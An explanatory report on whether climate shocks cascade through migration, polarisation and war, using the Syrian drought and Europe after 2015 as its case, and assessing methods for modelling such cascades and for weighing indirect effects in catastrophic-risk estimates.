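The best evidence that migrants contributed to unrest comes from *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2019), which used night-time light to estimate where people were moving. Drought-stricken districts became darker. Sunni Arab districts that became brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to have protests in 2011, perhaps because the newcomers added to existing grievances. Protests were more common where the drought had been less severe, as we would expect if it contributed to unrest by causing people to migrate.

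Night-time light is a crude way to count poor migrants, many of whom lived in tents. A district can also become brighter because its economy is growing or Iraqi refugees have settled there. Across all districts, the link between light and protest disappeared once Ash and Obradovich controlled for other differences.

Interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, however, suggest that migrants from the north-east played little part in the early unrest. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, conducted 32 interviews, and in only one did anyone say that these migrants had taken part. Several people from around Dara'a, the southern town where mass protest began, said that the migrants had left when the demonstrations started. Gleick objected to the small sample. Interviewing refugees in Jordan also limits the evidence, because migrants who had gone home to the north-east were unlikely to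 end up in a Jordanian camp.

The protesters' demands are better evidence. In March 2011, notables in Dara'a gave the president's envoy a list of 13 demands, including political freedom, the removal of the governor and cheaper fuel. None mentioned drought or migrants. The uprising also had obvious triggers. Governments had just fallen in Tunisia and Egypt, and police in Dara'a had tortured boys over anti-government graffiti.

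Migrants may have added to local grievances, but the evidence that they helped start the uprising is weak. A 2025 review from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation notes a similar disagreement in the wider literature, where some studies link climate migration to war in Syria and others suggest that it mainly leads to unrest such as protests. *Climate Change, Ecocide, and the Rise of Environmental Refugees* (López Bremme and Regilme, 2025) calls the war a case of "climate-exacerbated state collapse" rather than claiming a simple causal chain. This description is more defensible, but no evidence could refute it unless someone specifies how much climate contributed.

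### From repression to civil war and flight

How the protests turned into a war is much clearer. Security forces shot protesters, which brought more people onto the streets. Soldiers who refused to shoot left the army and formed armed groups. Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah later kept President Bashar al-Assad in power, while Turkey, the Gulf states and the United States armed various opponents. The drought doesn't help to explain these decisions. Tunisia also had mass protests, but its army refused to save the president and no civil war followed.

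The war then displaced more than half of Syria's pre-war population of 22 million, according to *Climate change, armed conflict, forced displacement, and epidemic-prone diseases*. *Neoliberal economic policies as a root cause of forced migration from Arab Spring countries* argues that economic policy was a deeper cause. Such policy may help explain the uprising, but the timing leaves little doubt that the war was the immediate cause of the displacement. By mid-2015 more than 4 million Syrians had registered as refugees in neighbouring countries and Egypt, and almost all of them had left since the war began in 2011.

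The same paper describes a rare attempt to test the whole chain from climate to asylum. In 2019 Guy Abel and colleagues found that drought made conflict more likely, and that this conflict increased asylum applications in 2011–15. The effect of climate on conflict appeared mainly in western Asia in 2010–12, when the Arab uprisings were also spreading from country to country, so the link their model found may be a coincidence.

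### European politics after 2015

About a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in 2015, and roughly half of them were Syrian. Many of the Syrians had spent years in neighbouring countries, and the UN refugee agency named aid cuts among their reasons for moving on. That summer, the World Food Programme cut its food vouchers in Lebanon to $13.50 per person a month because it was short of money.

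Support for the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) rose from about 4% in polls in the summer of 2015 to more than 10% early the next year. The party won 12.6% of the vote in 2017, up from 4.7% in 2013. The Sweden Democrats' share of the vote rose from 12.9% in 2014 to 17.5% in 2018. The speed of the AfD's rise makes the arrival of migrants a likely cause, but anti-immigration parties had already come first in Britain, France and Denmark in the 2014 European elections. The euro crisis and Islamist terrorism probably won votes for such parties too.

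Much of the effect may have come from people paying more attention to immigration. In 2019 James Dennison and Andrew Geddes found that Europeans' average attitudes to immigration had been stable, and that anti-immigration parties gained as voters came to see the issue as more important. But attitudes can polarise even when the average is stable. Wouter van der Brug and Eelco Harteveld found in surveys from 2014–16 that as asylum applications rose in western Europe, the left and right moved further apart in their attitudes to immigrants. They found no significant effect in southern or in central and eastern Europe.

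This is fairly good evidence that the arrivals increased ideological polarisation in part of Europe. It is weaker evidence on whether people came to dislike their opponents more. Half of those who crossed the sea came from countries other than Syria, mainly Afghanistan and Iraq, so the Syrian war was only partly responsible.

### The Brexit vote

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. Britain had received only about 3% of the EU's asylum applications in 2015, but the pictures from the continent were hard to avoid. In September 2015, 56% of people polled by Ipsos MORI named immigration among the most important issues facing the country, a record at the time. A week before the vote, the UK Independence Party published a poster of refugees queuing at the Slovenian border under the words "Breaking Point".

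Remain would have won if about 635,000 Leave voters had switched sides, so even a small effect from the arrivals could have been decisive, as could many other influences. David Cameron had promised a referendum in January 2013, long before the arrivals, and most of the immigration that voters had experienced was unrelated to Syria. Thiemo Fetzer estimated in 2019 that cuts to public spending had raised the Leave vote by enough to change the result. Sascha Becker, Fetzer and Dennis Novy found that education, income and local industry explained differences in the Leave vote between districts much better than immigration did. But comparing districts misses the effect of national television coverage.

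Nobody has shown that the arrivals swung the referendum, though they may have. The vote clearly divided people. Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley found that Leavers and Remainers came to dislike each other about as much as supporters of rival parties do.

### Migrants as a means of pressure between states

The political scientist Kelly Greenhill explains that a government is most vulnerable to blackmail with migrants when its country is divided, with one camp demanding that it keep them out and another that it protect them. Whatever the government does will anger one camp, so it may prefer to give in to the blackmailer. Greenhill counted at least 56 attempts at such coercion between 1951 and 2006, and judged that the coercing side got at least part of what it wanted in nearly three-quarters of them. The true success rate may be lower, because threats that the target ignored are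 easy to overlook.

In March 2016 the EU promised Turkey up to €6 billion to support refugees, and Turkey agreed to stop boats and take back people who reached the Greek islands. Sea arrivals in Greece fell from more than 850,000 in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2017, though Balkan countries had also closed the route north just before the deal. Turkey could now put pressure on the EU by threatening to let refugees leave. In October 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan threatened to send 3.6 million refugees to Europe if the EU called his invasion of north-eastern Syria an occupation. In February 2020, after an air strike in Syria killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers, Turkey said it would no longer stop people from leaving. Thousands went to the Greek border, where police drove them back with tear gas, and Greece stopped accepting asylum applications for a month.

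Belarus tried something similar in 2021, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. It let in thousands of people, mainly from the Middle East, and steered them to the borders of Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. Poland forced many of them back and built a fence, and more than a dozen people died in the border forests. The EU added sanctions instead of lifting them. Such pressure harms migrants and damages relations between states, but none of these cases led to war.

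### Whether the loop closed

To complete the feedback loop, Europe's divisions would have had to cause more war or displacement. Border policy is the closest example. While the EU was pressing Turkey to reduce departures, Turkey was closing its own border with Syria and building a wall along it. When government forces attacked Idlib in the winter of 2019–20, nearly a million people fled, and most could get no further than the Turkish border. The closed border left them in danger, but it didn't cause the offensive that drove them out. Turkey also had its own reasons for building the wall, including terrorist attacks and public hostility to refugees.

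That hostility may have contributed to a smaller feedback loop within the region, in which migration encouraged war and war displaced more people. Erdoğan said that Turkey's 2019 invasion of northern Syria would create a zone where up to 2 million refugees could resettle. His party had just lost the Istanbul mayoral election, and many Turks wanted the Syrians to leave. The invasion displaced about 200,000 people. However, its main purpose was to drive back a Kurdish militia that Turkey regards as terrorist, so it might well have happened without any refugees.

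The aid cuts that pushed refugees towards Europe came before the political reaction there, so that reaction can't have caused the cuts. Afterwards, European governments spent billions on refugees in Turkey, Lebanon and Jordan, partly to keep them there. But some governments also used their foreign aid budgets to pay for asylum seekers at home, which took about 28% of Britain's aid budget in 2023. Less aid abroad could cause more displacement, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

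There is even less evidence that polarisation in Europe led to war. France and Britain bombed Islamic State in Syria more heavily after its attacks on Paris in November 2015, and some of the attackers had entered Europe among the refugees. But both governments were responding to terrorism, which would have been a reason to act even if their countries had not been polarised.

Several things weakened the loop. European states had working courts and elections, and their anti-immigration parties could hope to win power by votes. The refugees brought no army with them, unlike those in Zaire. Many also found work, and by 2024, 64% of those who had come to Germany in 2015 were employed. The deal with Turkey reduced arrivals, but partly by leaving the burden on poorer countries. The climate part of the loop was too slow to matter, because a government elected in 2016 could hardly affect rainfall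 for decades.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, after an offensive of less than two weeks. Wars elsewhere had weakened his protectors. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. One war can therefore help end another, an effect missing from the loops Lawrence and colleagues describe.

Germany, Austria, Britain and others stopped deciding Syrian asylum claims within days of Assad's fall. By September 2025, a million refugees and 1.8 million internally displaced people had gone home, according to the UN refugee agency, and hundreds of thousands more refugees returned in 2026.

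European politics did not return to what it had been before 2015. In Germany's February 2025 election, the AfD won 20.8% of the vote, its best national result until then, although new asylum applications had fallen by about 30% in 2024. This fits Spaiser and colleagues' suggestion that polarisation is hard to reverse. But Germany's economy was also stagnating, and a series of attacks by asylum seekers had kept immigration in the news.

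Displacement also continued in Syria in 2025. In March, fighters who mostly supported the new government killed about 1,400 people, mainly civilians from Assad's Alawite minority, and tens of thousands fled to Lebanon. Fighting around the Druze city of Suwayda displaced nearly 200,000 more in July. Syria also had one of its worst droughts in decades that year, but both outbreaks of violence had clear political and sectarian causes, so the timing alone is not a reason to attribute them to the drought.

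## Methods for modelling cascades

Lawrence and colleagues drew loops between nationalism, migration and war but did not measure them. Other methods quantify such links through expert scores, simulations and forecasts of war deaths. Greater precision doesn't always mean better evidence, because some of the most precise results come from inputs that the researchers chose themselves. Most of the methods that have done well in tests cover a single link. No model of the whole chain from a climate shock through migration and polarisation to war seems to have passed a test against later events.

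### Causal maps

A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs amplifies a change, and one with an odd number dampens it.

In *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024) mapped the possible routes from climate change through food insecurity to societal collapse. They screened about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards: 9 on starvation, 20 on deaths in conflict and 12 on emigration. They drew a diagram for each one, then merged roughly 950 variables and 1,150 links into a single map with 39 variables and 105 links. The map contains 32,000 feedback loops, but this count is a poor measure of danger because any closed path counts as a loop and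 a few extra links can create thousands.

The thickness of an arrow on the map shows how many studies support the link, not how strong the effect is. It can also overstate the evidence. When a study connected world food prices directly to conflict, Richards and colleagues routed the connection through national prices, access to food and food insecurity. This thickened every arrow on the route, although the study may not have tested any of them separately. When studies disagreed about a relationship, the map shows only the version with the most support, so a split of six to five would look like agreement.

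Richards and colleagues found no study linking starvation, conflict or emigration to the collapse of a present-day society because, by their definition, no such collapse has happened. The map is most useful for finding gaps like this one.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* includes a network map of risks based on survey respondents' opinions. In August and September 2025, 934 people from business, government, universities and elsewhere answered the survey. Each was given 10 risks from a list of 33 and asked to choose up to five other risks that each of the 10 was likely to trigger. If everyone considered all 10 of their risks, about 280 people considered each one. The Forum counted the answers and left out links that fewer than 25% of respondents chose.

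These links show which risks respondents associate with each other, so two risks that are often in the news together could get a link even if neither affects the other. A chain of three links is also not a forecast, because respondents were asked about only one step at a time.

### Expert matrices

Experts can also score the strength of each link. In this invented example, scores run from 0 (no influence) to 3 (strong influence).

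| Influence of | On migration | On polarisation | On war | Direct total | Two-step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Polarisation | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| War | 3 | 1 | – | 4 | 7 |

MICMAC, which Michel Godet and colleagues developed in France in the 1970s, identifies factors whose influence is mostly indirect. It multiplies the matrix by itself, as in the earlier series for adding up indirect harm. Polarisation has the lowest direct total, but it affects war, which strongly affects migration. Polarisation's two-step total is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, which puts it ahead of migration.

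Analysts normally keep multiplying until the ranking settles, but here it never does. The three-step totals are 8 for migration and 7 for polarisation, and the two keep swapping places after that. A more general problem is that the multiplication treats a 3 as three times as strong as a 1, which the experts may not have meant.

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses similar scores to find consistent combinations of factors. Suppose each factor in the table can be high or low, and that a high factor pushes another up by the score shown while a low one pushes it down by the same amount. High migration is then inconsistent with little war, because war is the only factor in the table that affects migration. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent, one with all the factors high and one with all of them low.

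This result follows from a few invented scores, so it does not show that societies tip between peace and turmoil. If the experts changed the effect of polarisation on war from 1 to −1, no combination would be consistent. Real evidence on that link is weak, so an analyst should at least report how the results change with the score.

Experts can estimate probabilities directly instead, as eleven of them did for climate and armed conflict. However, people can then use the estimates without asking how the event would come about. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential example, a 1994 survey in which the economist William Nordhaus asked economists and scientists how likely warming was to cause an economic loss on the scale of the Great Depression. For 3°C of warming by 2090, their answers ranged from 0 to 30%. Natural scientists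 averaged 12%, and economists outside environmental economics averaged 0.4%. Nordhaus did not ask how warming would cause such a loss. He and Joseph Boyer later doubled the average estimates without further explanation and used them in a model of the climate and the economy, where such catastrophes made up about two-thirds of the estimated damage from climate change.

### Scenarios

Scenario methods describe sequences of events rather than single links. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) builds on a method that Amos Perlmutter and the game theorist Reinhard Selten developed for international crises. Experts list the actors, each actor's goals, fears, beliefs and possible actions, and the outside events that might intervene. These lists generate trees in which each branch is a decision or an event. The analyst finds the "most rational path" by working backwards from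 the last decision and keeping the option that each actor would prefer. A separate calculation finds the most likely path.

For example, suppose a government would close its border only if its neighbour wouldn't retaliate, and the neighbour would prefer to retaliate. On the most rational path, the border stays open. The method needs only rankings of preferences, so it works when nobody can give exact probabilities, and other people can check the assumptions. But it omits any branch that nobody thought of, and one mistake about what a leader wants can change the whole path.

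*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 model from Stanford University, assigns numbers to narrative scenarios for the world up to 2075. It uses 19 indicators, such as economic output and trade, and five catastrophes, including a world war and runaway AI. When catastrophes occur separately, they mostly slow growth, by 50% for a "high" impact and 30% for a "medium" one. When they coincide, growth turns negative and barely recovers. In the worst case, the model also multiplies the decline by 1.1 to 1.3.

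The paper concludes that the world would recover from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but that three to five at once, with a modest interaction between them, would put humanity on a path towards extinction. The limited recovery and the interaction are both assumptions, so the model can't be evidence for either. The model also leaves out deaths, and a falling economic index is a poor guide to whether people survive. The paper describes its results as a set of if-then conditions, which is fairer than its headline conclusion.

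### System dynamics and trade networks

System dynamics turns a causal loop diagram into equations. A "stock", such as the number of displaced people, rises as people flee and falls as they return. A computer updates every stock at each time step. Unlike the simple matrix series, these models can include delays, thresholds and limits. But many different sets of equations can fit the same historical data.

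The best-known example is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. In 2020 Gaya Herrington compared its scenarios with data on population, industry, food and pollution. Of the two scenarios that fitted best, one ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other in a much milder decline because of new technology. The two had hardly diverged by then, so the data couldn't show which was more likely.

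Trade network models start with how much each country produces, imports and exports. When a country's harvest fails, it cuts its exports by some rule, and the countries that buy from it pass part of the shortage on to their own customers. In 2023 Moritz Laber and colleagues simulated the complete loss of Ukraine's farm production with a model that also tracks products used to make others, such as maize used for chicken feed. In the simulation, some countries lost up to 89% of their sunflower oil and 85% of their maize directly, and up to 25% of their poultry meat indirectly.

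These models are good at showing who is exposed. They tend to overestimate the final shortage if they keep trade patterns fixed, because real importers look for other suppliers. They can also underestimate it if they leave out export bans like those of 2007–08.

### Simulating people who flee

In agent-based models, each simulated person follows a rule, and the movement of the whole population emerges from what these individuals do. In Flee, which Diana Suleimenova, David Bell and Derek Groen tested in 2017, people in a conflict zone always move the next day. People in other towns have a 30% chance of moving each day, and people in camps have a 0.1% chance.

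In Flee, the probability that a simulated person goes to a nearby place is proportional to the place's attractiveness divided by its distance. Camps have an attractiveness of 2, ordinary towns 1 and conflict zones 0.25. If someone can reach a camp 100 km away, a town 50 km away or a conflict zone 25 km away, the weights are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The person therefore has a 40% chance of going to the camp, a 40% chance of going to the town and a 20% chance of going to the conflict zone.

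In simulations of conflicts in Burundi, the Central African Republic and Mali, the Flee model correctly predicted the destinations of more than 75% of refugees after the first 12 days, and it did better than simple alternatives. This is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send tents. But the researchers gave the model the total number of refugees and the locations of the fighting, so the test does not show whether Flee can predict the start of a war or how many people it will displace.

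Flee's standard rule also leaves out people copying one another. Kushwaha, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Pulses, waves, and cascades in collective migration dynamics*, build their model around this copying. The chance that a person is ready to move is e^h/(1 + e^h), where h is the person's own tendency plus J times the share of people nearby who are ready to move. If the person's own tendency is −2 and J is 4, the chance is 12% when nobody else is ready, 50% when half of them are and 88% when everyone is.

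For some values of J and the other inputs, migration in this model surges and falls without any outside shock. A researcher who saw such a surge after a battle or drought could overestimate the event's effect on migration. Kushwaha and colleagues show that their model can produce fluctuations like those in data from Somalia and Sicily, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it operates.

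*Walking Through Complex Spatial Patterns of Climate and Conflict-Induced Displacements* (Carranza, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses 20,220 records of displacement in Somalia that give people's origins and destinations but not their routes. It simulates journeys by moving from settlement to settlement in proportion to the recorded flows. This can combine different people's moves into one journey. If some families went from A to B and others from B to C, the model produces journeys from A to C, even if nobody made one. The same problem arises when researchers combine separate studies of migration, votes and war into one cascade.

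### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Suppose drought strikes in 10% of years, and food crises occur in 60% of drought years and 20% of other years. Food crises then occur in 24% of years (6% with drought and 18% without), so the chance that a year with a food crisis also had a drought is 6/24, or 25%. Bayesian networks handle uncertainty well and can combine data with expert judgement. Standard versions can't contain loops, so to include feedback a modeller has to represent migration this year and migration next year as separate variables.

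People can also mistake a probability read from a network for a prediction of what would happen if something changed. Lai and Yanushkevich (2023), in *Causal Models Applied to the Patterns of Human Migration due to Climate Change*, built a network of monthly immigration to Canada's ten provinces. When they entered about 1,445 refugees a month, the network gave a 56.73% probability that a province with that many refugees was Ontario. They call this figure the "impact" on Ontario. They also conclude that only Ontario could accommodate 15,000 immigrants a month, but the network has no variables for housing, schools or hospitals.

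The same paper uses three machine-learning models to forecast immigration. The average error was 1.9 to 2.3 times the typical change from one month to the next, depending on the model and the amount of past data. A ratio below 1 would be better than repeating the previous month's number. That is a harsh comparison, because the models forecast a year ahead while the simple rule uses a new number every month. Even so, these scores don't support Lai and Yanushkevich's description of the models as effective.

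### How fighting spreads

Conflict researchers have much more data. In *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict*, Kushwaha and Lee (2022) divided Africa into irregular cells and recorded which ones had battles in each period between 1997 and 2019. They then tested whether fighting in one cell helped predict fighting in a neighbouring cell in the following period, beyond what the neighbour's own past predicted. They kept a link between two cells only if it was stronger than at least 95% of the links they got after shuffling the dates.

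Joining the linked battles produced chains that matched known conflicts, such as the one with Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. The method worked best with periods of a week to a few months and cells about 60–400 km across. These ranges partly reflect cut-offs that Kushwaha and Lee chose, including a requirement that chains contain at least three-quarters of the battles.

A link of this kind shows that fighting in one place helps predict fighting in another, but not that one causes the other. A third factor, such as an army moving along a road, could cause both. The method is also limited to adjacent cells, so it can't detect a war that causes unrest on another continent by raising the price of bread.

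### Forecasting deaths in war

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. For *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) asked other teams to forecast the same deaths, and 13 took part. Each team had to give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, because a single best guess doesn't show the small chance of a month with very many deaths.

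The main score compares the whole forecast with what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. The score is 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people die. A second, more cautious forecaster, who gives equal chances to no deaths and 120 deaths, scores 30 in both cases. If each outcome happens once, the second forecaster does better, with an average score of 30 compared with about 41 for the first.

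This table gives average scores for 2018–2023. The country scores cover the whole world, and the grid scores cover squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East.

| Forecast | Countries | Grid squares |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 0.449 |
| The latest month's deaths continue | 158.2 | 2.145 |
| Any of the past 12 months could recur | 49.4 | 0.506 |
| The same, with neighbouring squares included | – | 0.448 |
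| Top-ranked grid model | – | 0.436 |

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) presents the model that ranked first among the grid models in a live test from July 2024 to June 2025. It combines many decision trees, first to estimate the chance of any deaths and then to estimate their number. But from 2018 to 2023 its average score was only about 3% better than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere. The gap was 10% in 2018 and less than 1% in 2022, when a few extremely deadly months dominated the scores.

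These percentages make the model look worse than it is. More than 99% of squares have no deaths in a typical month, so hardly any forecasts affect the average. The best version of the model improved on each year's best simple rule by 0.007 points. Judging by the paper's simulations, that is like correctly placing another 3–4% of the cases in which people died. The gain is probably real, but small. The model was also better at predicting where people would die than when, which is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to act before a war starts.

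Simple rules can fail badly too. A rule that assumed the latest month would repeat itself did worst of all, mainly because of 2023. The data for that year's forecasts ended in October 2022, just before a ceasefire ended very heavy fighting in Ethiopia, so the rule predicted that the fighting would continue. But in an earlier ViEWS competition, a rule that predicted no change beat most of the sophisticated models on common measures, according to Hegre and colleagues.

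Most of the skill in these forecasts comes from data on where fighting has recently occurred. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reproduces ViEWS results on two measures for which higher is better. Adding conflict history to a basic model raised the scores from 0.632 and 0.049 to 0.892 and 0.225. Adding social and geographic data as well raised them only to 0.923 and 0.227. HydraNet, the model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), uses only past patterns of violence and still beats the 2020 version of ViEWS on its main measure.

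A model can therefore forecast war fairly well without including any link from drought, migration or polarisation to war, so a good forecasting score is not evidence for those links. They may still exist, since earlier fighting may already reflect them.

### Why one good link does not validate a chain

Testing a chain is harder than testing its individual links. Flee predicts where refugees go, given the total number of refugees, but in a chain that number would have to come from another model's forecast, which adds its own errors. The data for different links also tend to come from different places. An estimate of how refugees affect votes in Denmark may not apply to the countries next to a war in Africa.

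Errors multiply along a chain of estimates. Suppose a chain has three links, and the estimate of each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If all three are too high by that much, the estimate of the final effect is too high by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the final estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because journals favour striking results, which pushes the estimates in the same direction.

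Models of the most important events are the hardest to test because those events are rare. Suppose one model puts the chance of a great-power war at 1% a year and another at 2%. Fifty years without such a war would happen 61% of the time if the first model were right and 36% of the time if the second were, so that record would barely help to choose between them. Nobody can check long-range projections, such as the World Bank's estimates of climate migration by 2050, for decades.

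Most cascades also take longer than the period forecasters can cover. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests its model over six months, on the grounds that 12 months is probably too long for reliable forecasts of this type. The chain of events from Syria's drought to the German election of 2017 took about a decade.

A fair test of a model of the whole chain would use many similar shocks, such as 50 severe droughts. The modellers would give the model only what people knew when each drought began, publish its forecasts of migration, polarisation and conflict in advance, and then compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming no change. Even moderate success would be better evidence for the model than a close fit to one famous case.

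### Warning signals before a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, much as a ball rolls back more slowly after a push in a shallow basin than in a deep one. Because each disturbance lasts longer, the system's state varies more and successive measurements become more strongly correlated. Ecologists and climate scientists look for both signs in data.

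Kopp and colleagues explain that these signs are useful only if the system's normal ups and downs are fast enough to measure a change in them, and the shift itself is slow by comparison. A yearly survey of polarisation gives only 20 data points in two decades, too few to detect a subtle change in its variability.

Where these conditions hold, a signal can show that a system is becoming less resilient, but not when a crisis will start or which other systems it will reach. Larger swings in migration might mean only that wars have become more frequent. A large enough shock can also cause a crisis without warning, by pushing the ball over the rim of a basin that was still deep. As Kopp and colleagues stress, not every economic shock from climate change involves a tipping point, so the absence of a signal doesn't mean that a system is safe.

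### AI forecasters and simulated people

AI models have become serious forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that includes questions about armed conflict. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. After an adjustment for difficulty, a group of people with excellent forecasting records scored 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may well have closed. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

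These tests consist largely of separate questions whose answers are known within weeks or months. AI could help with chains of events by cheaply answering thousands of conditional questions, such as how likely a government is to close its border if 100,000 refugees arrive. But researchers can score such an answer only if the refugees do arrive. Testing AI on past events is also risky, because the model may have read about the outcome during training.

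Language models can also play the people in a simulation. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later. Results on new tasks have been much weaker. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their simulated "twins" in 19 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the two.

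Simulations of crises, such as Kenneth Payne's nuclear war games, are even harder to check because no record exists of real leaders in the same situations. Pitz and Ferraz suggest a more modest role for language models, which would extract actors and their relationships from documents while formal rules catch contradictions. This could make scenario work much faster, though a consistent scenario can still be wrong.

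### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable method | Test to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Which links might exist, and which lack evidence? | Causal loop diagram | Did studies test each arrow separately? |
| What do experts think, and are their views consistent? | Cross-impact matrix | Do the results survive small changes in the scores? |
| How might leaders respond to one another? | Scenario tree | Would other experts draw the same branches? |
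| Which countries would run short of food? | Trade network model | Does it match past shortages? |
| Where will refugees go once a war has started? | Agent-based model such as Flee | What share went to the predicted places? |
| Where will people die in conflict in the coming months? | Statistical forecast such as ViEWS | Does it beat simple rules? |
| How likely is a whole chain of effects? | No tested method; several models with wide ranges | Did the forecasts come before the events? |

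## How much indirect effects should count in estimates of catastrophic risk

No model of a whole cascade has passed a test, but people who compare dangers still have to decide how much weight to give indirect effects. The main argument for giving them a lot of weight is that droughts, pandemics and other shocks make war more likely and weaken cooperation between countries, which in turn makes a global catastrophe more likely. If so, a shock that could never end civilisation by itself still matters, because it raises the chance that something else will. The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the effect.

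### War as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord popularised the idea of a risk factor in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the effective altruism movement, cites the book and defines a risk factor as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. A security factor decreases that probability.

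Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guessed that existential risk over the next century would be about a tenth lower if no such war could happen. Since he put the total risk at one in six, the threat of great-power war accounted for more than one percentage point of it, more than most of the specific dangers he assessed.

The same reasoning applies to global catastrophes that humanity would survive. In an invented example, a catastrophe is 5% likely if there is a war and 1% likely if there isn't, and a shock raises the chance of war from 10% to 12%.

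| | Without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| War, then catastrophe | 10% × 5% = 0.50% | 12% × 5% = 0.60% |
| No war, but catastrophe | 90% × 1% = 0.90% | 88% × 1% = 0.88% |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 1.40% | 1.48% |

If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the increase of 0.08 percentage points in its probability amounts to 640,000 expected deaths, far more than most droughts or storms cause directly.

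Weaker cooperation could matter more than war, because it adds danger in the much likelier case that no war breaks out. If the shock also raised the risk without a war from 1% to 1.2%, the total would be about 1.66%, and the shock would have added three times as much risk as it would through war alone.

The calculation is correct only if war itself causes the whole difference between 5% and 1%. Wars are more likely when countries already distrust each other, and distrust could lead to a catastrophe without a war. If distrust explains half of the difference, the extra wars add only 0.04 percentage points.

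### Evidence that shocks lead to war and weaken cooperation

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that countries have usually developed nuclear weapons during or after conflicts. The United States built the first ones during World War II, India began its programme after fighting China, and Pakistan began its own after losing to India in 1971. The worry is that a future conflict would push governments to develop advanced AI just as hastily. This history is fairly good evidence that war speeds up dangerous technology. There is much less evidence that disasters make war between great powers more likely, since most research on droughts and displacement concerns violence within countries.

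The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, an update to his book, observes that people united against Covid-19 at first but soon divided along existing political and national lines. He also notes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine damaged US-Russian relations just as the two countries needed to replace New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, which was due to expire in February 2026. But Covid also led to several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least two. A shock can therefore improve defences while weakening cooperation, and a few cases can't show which effect is usually larger.

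### Long chains and many paths

The objection that long chains of events are improbable is strongest when each step is unlikely to follow from the one before. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 30% chance of happening given the one before, the probability of the whole chain is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

The network reply in *Systemic Cascading Risks* is strongest when many routes lead to the same result. If fifty independent paths each have a 0.24% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)⁵⁰, or about 11%.

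Many real paths share links, so they are not independent. Forty of the fifty might require the same government to collapse, or the same two nuclear powers to go to war. The table shows the result if all fifty paths share their first few links and are independent after that.

| Links that all fifty paths share | Chance that at least one path leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 10% |
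| 2 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.24% |

Assuming independence therefore makes the risk look too high. If every path requires a war between great powers, for example, the total can't exceed the chance of that war. Double counting has the same effect. "Bread riots bring down the government" and "the government falls after protests over food prices" describe the same path. If the fifty paths are only ten, the chance falls from 11% to 2.4%, even if those ten are independent. Listing only harmful paths also leaves out those that reduce the danger, such as a famine that persuades rival governments to cooperate on aid.

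The objection to long chains can lead to underestimates of risk when the same conditions make every link more likely. Suppose a country is fragile half of the time, when each link in a five-link chain has a 50% chance of holding, and stable the other half, when each has a 10% chance. The average chance per link is 30%, and multiplying the averages gives the whole chain a probability of 0.24%. The actual probability is 1.6%, more than six times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the fragile periods.

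The network reply is a good reason not to dismiss an effect just because it is several steps away. It can't show that the total risk is large, since nobody knows how many separate paths there are or how likely each one is. *Systemic Cascading Risks* presents its pathways as plausible but makes no strong claims about their probability.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

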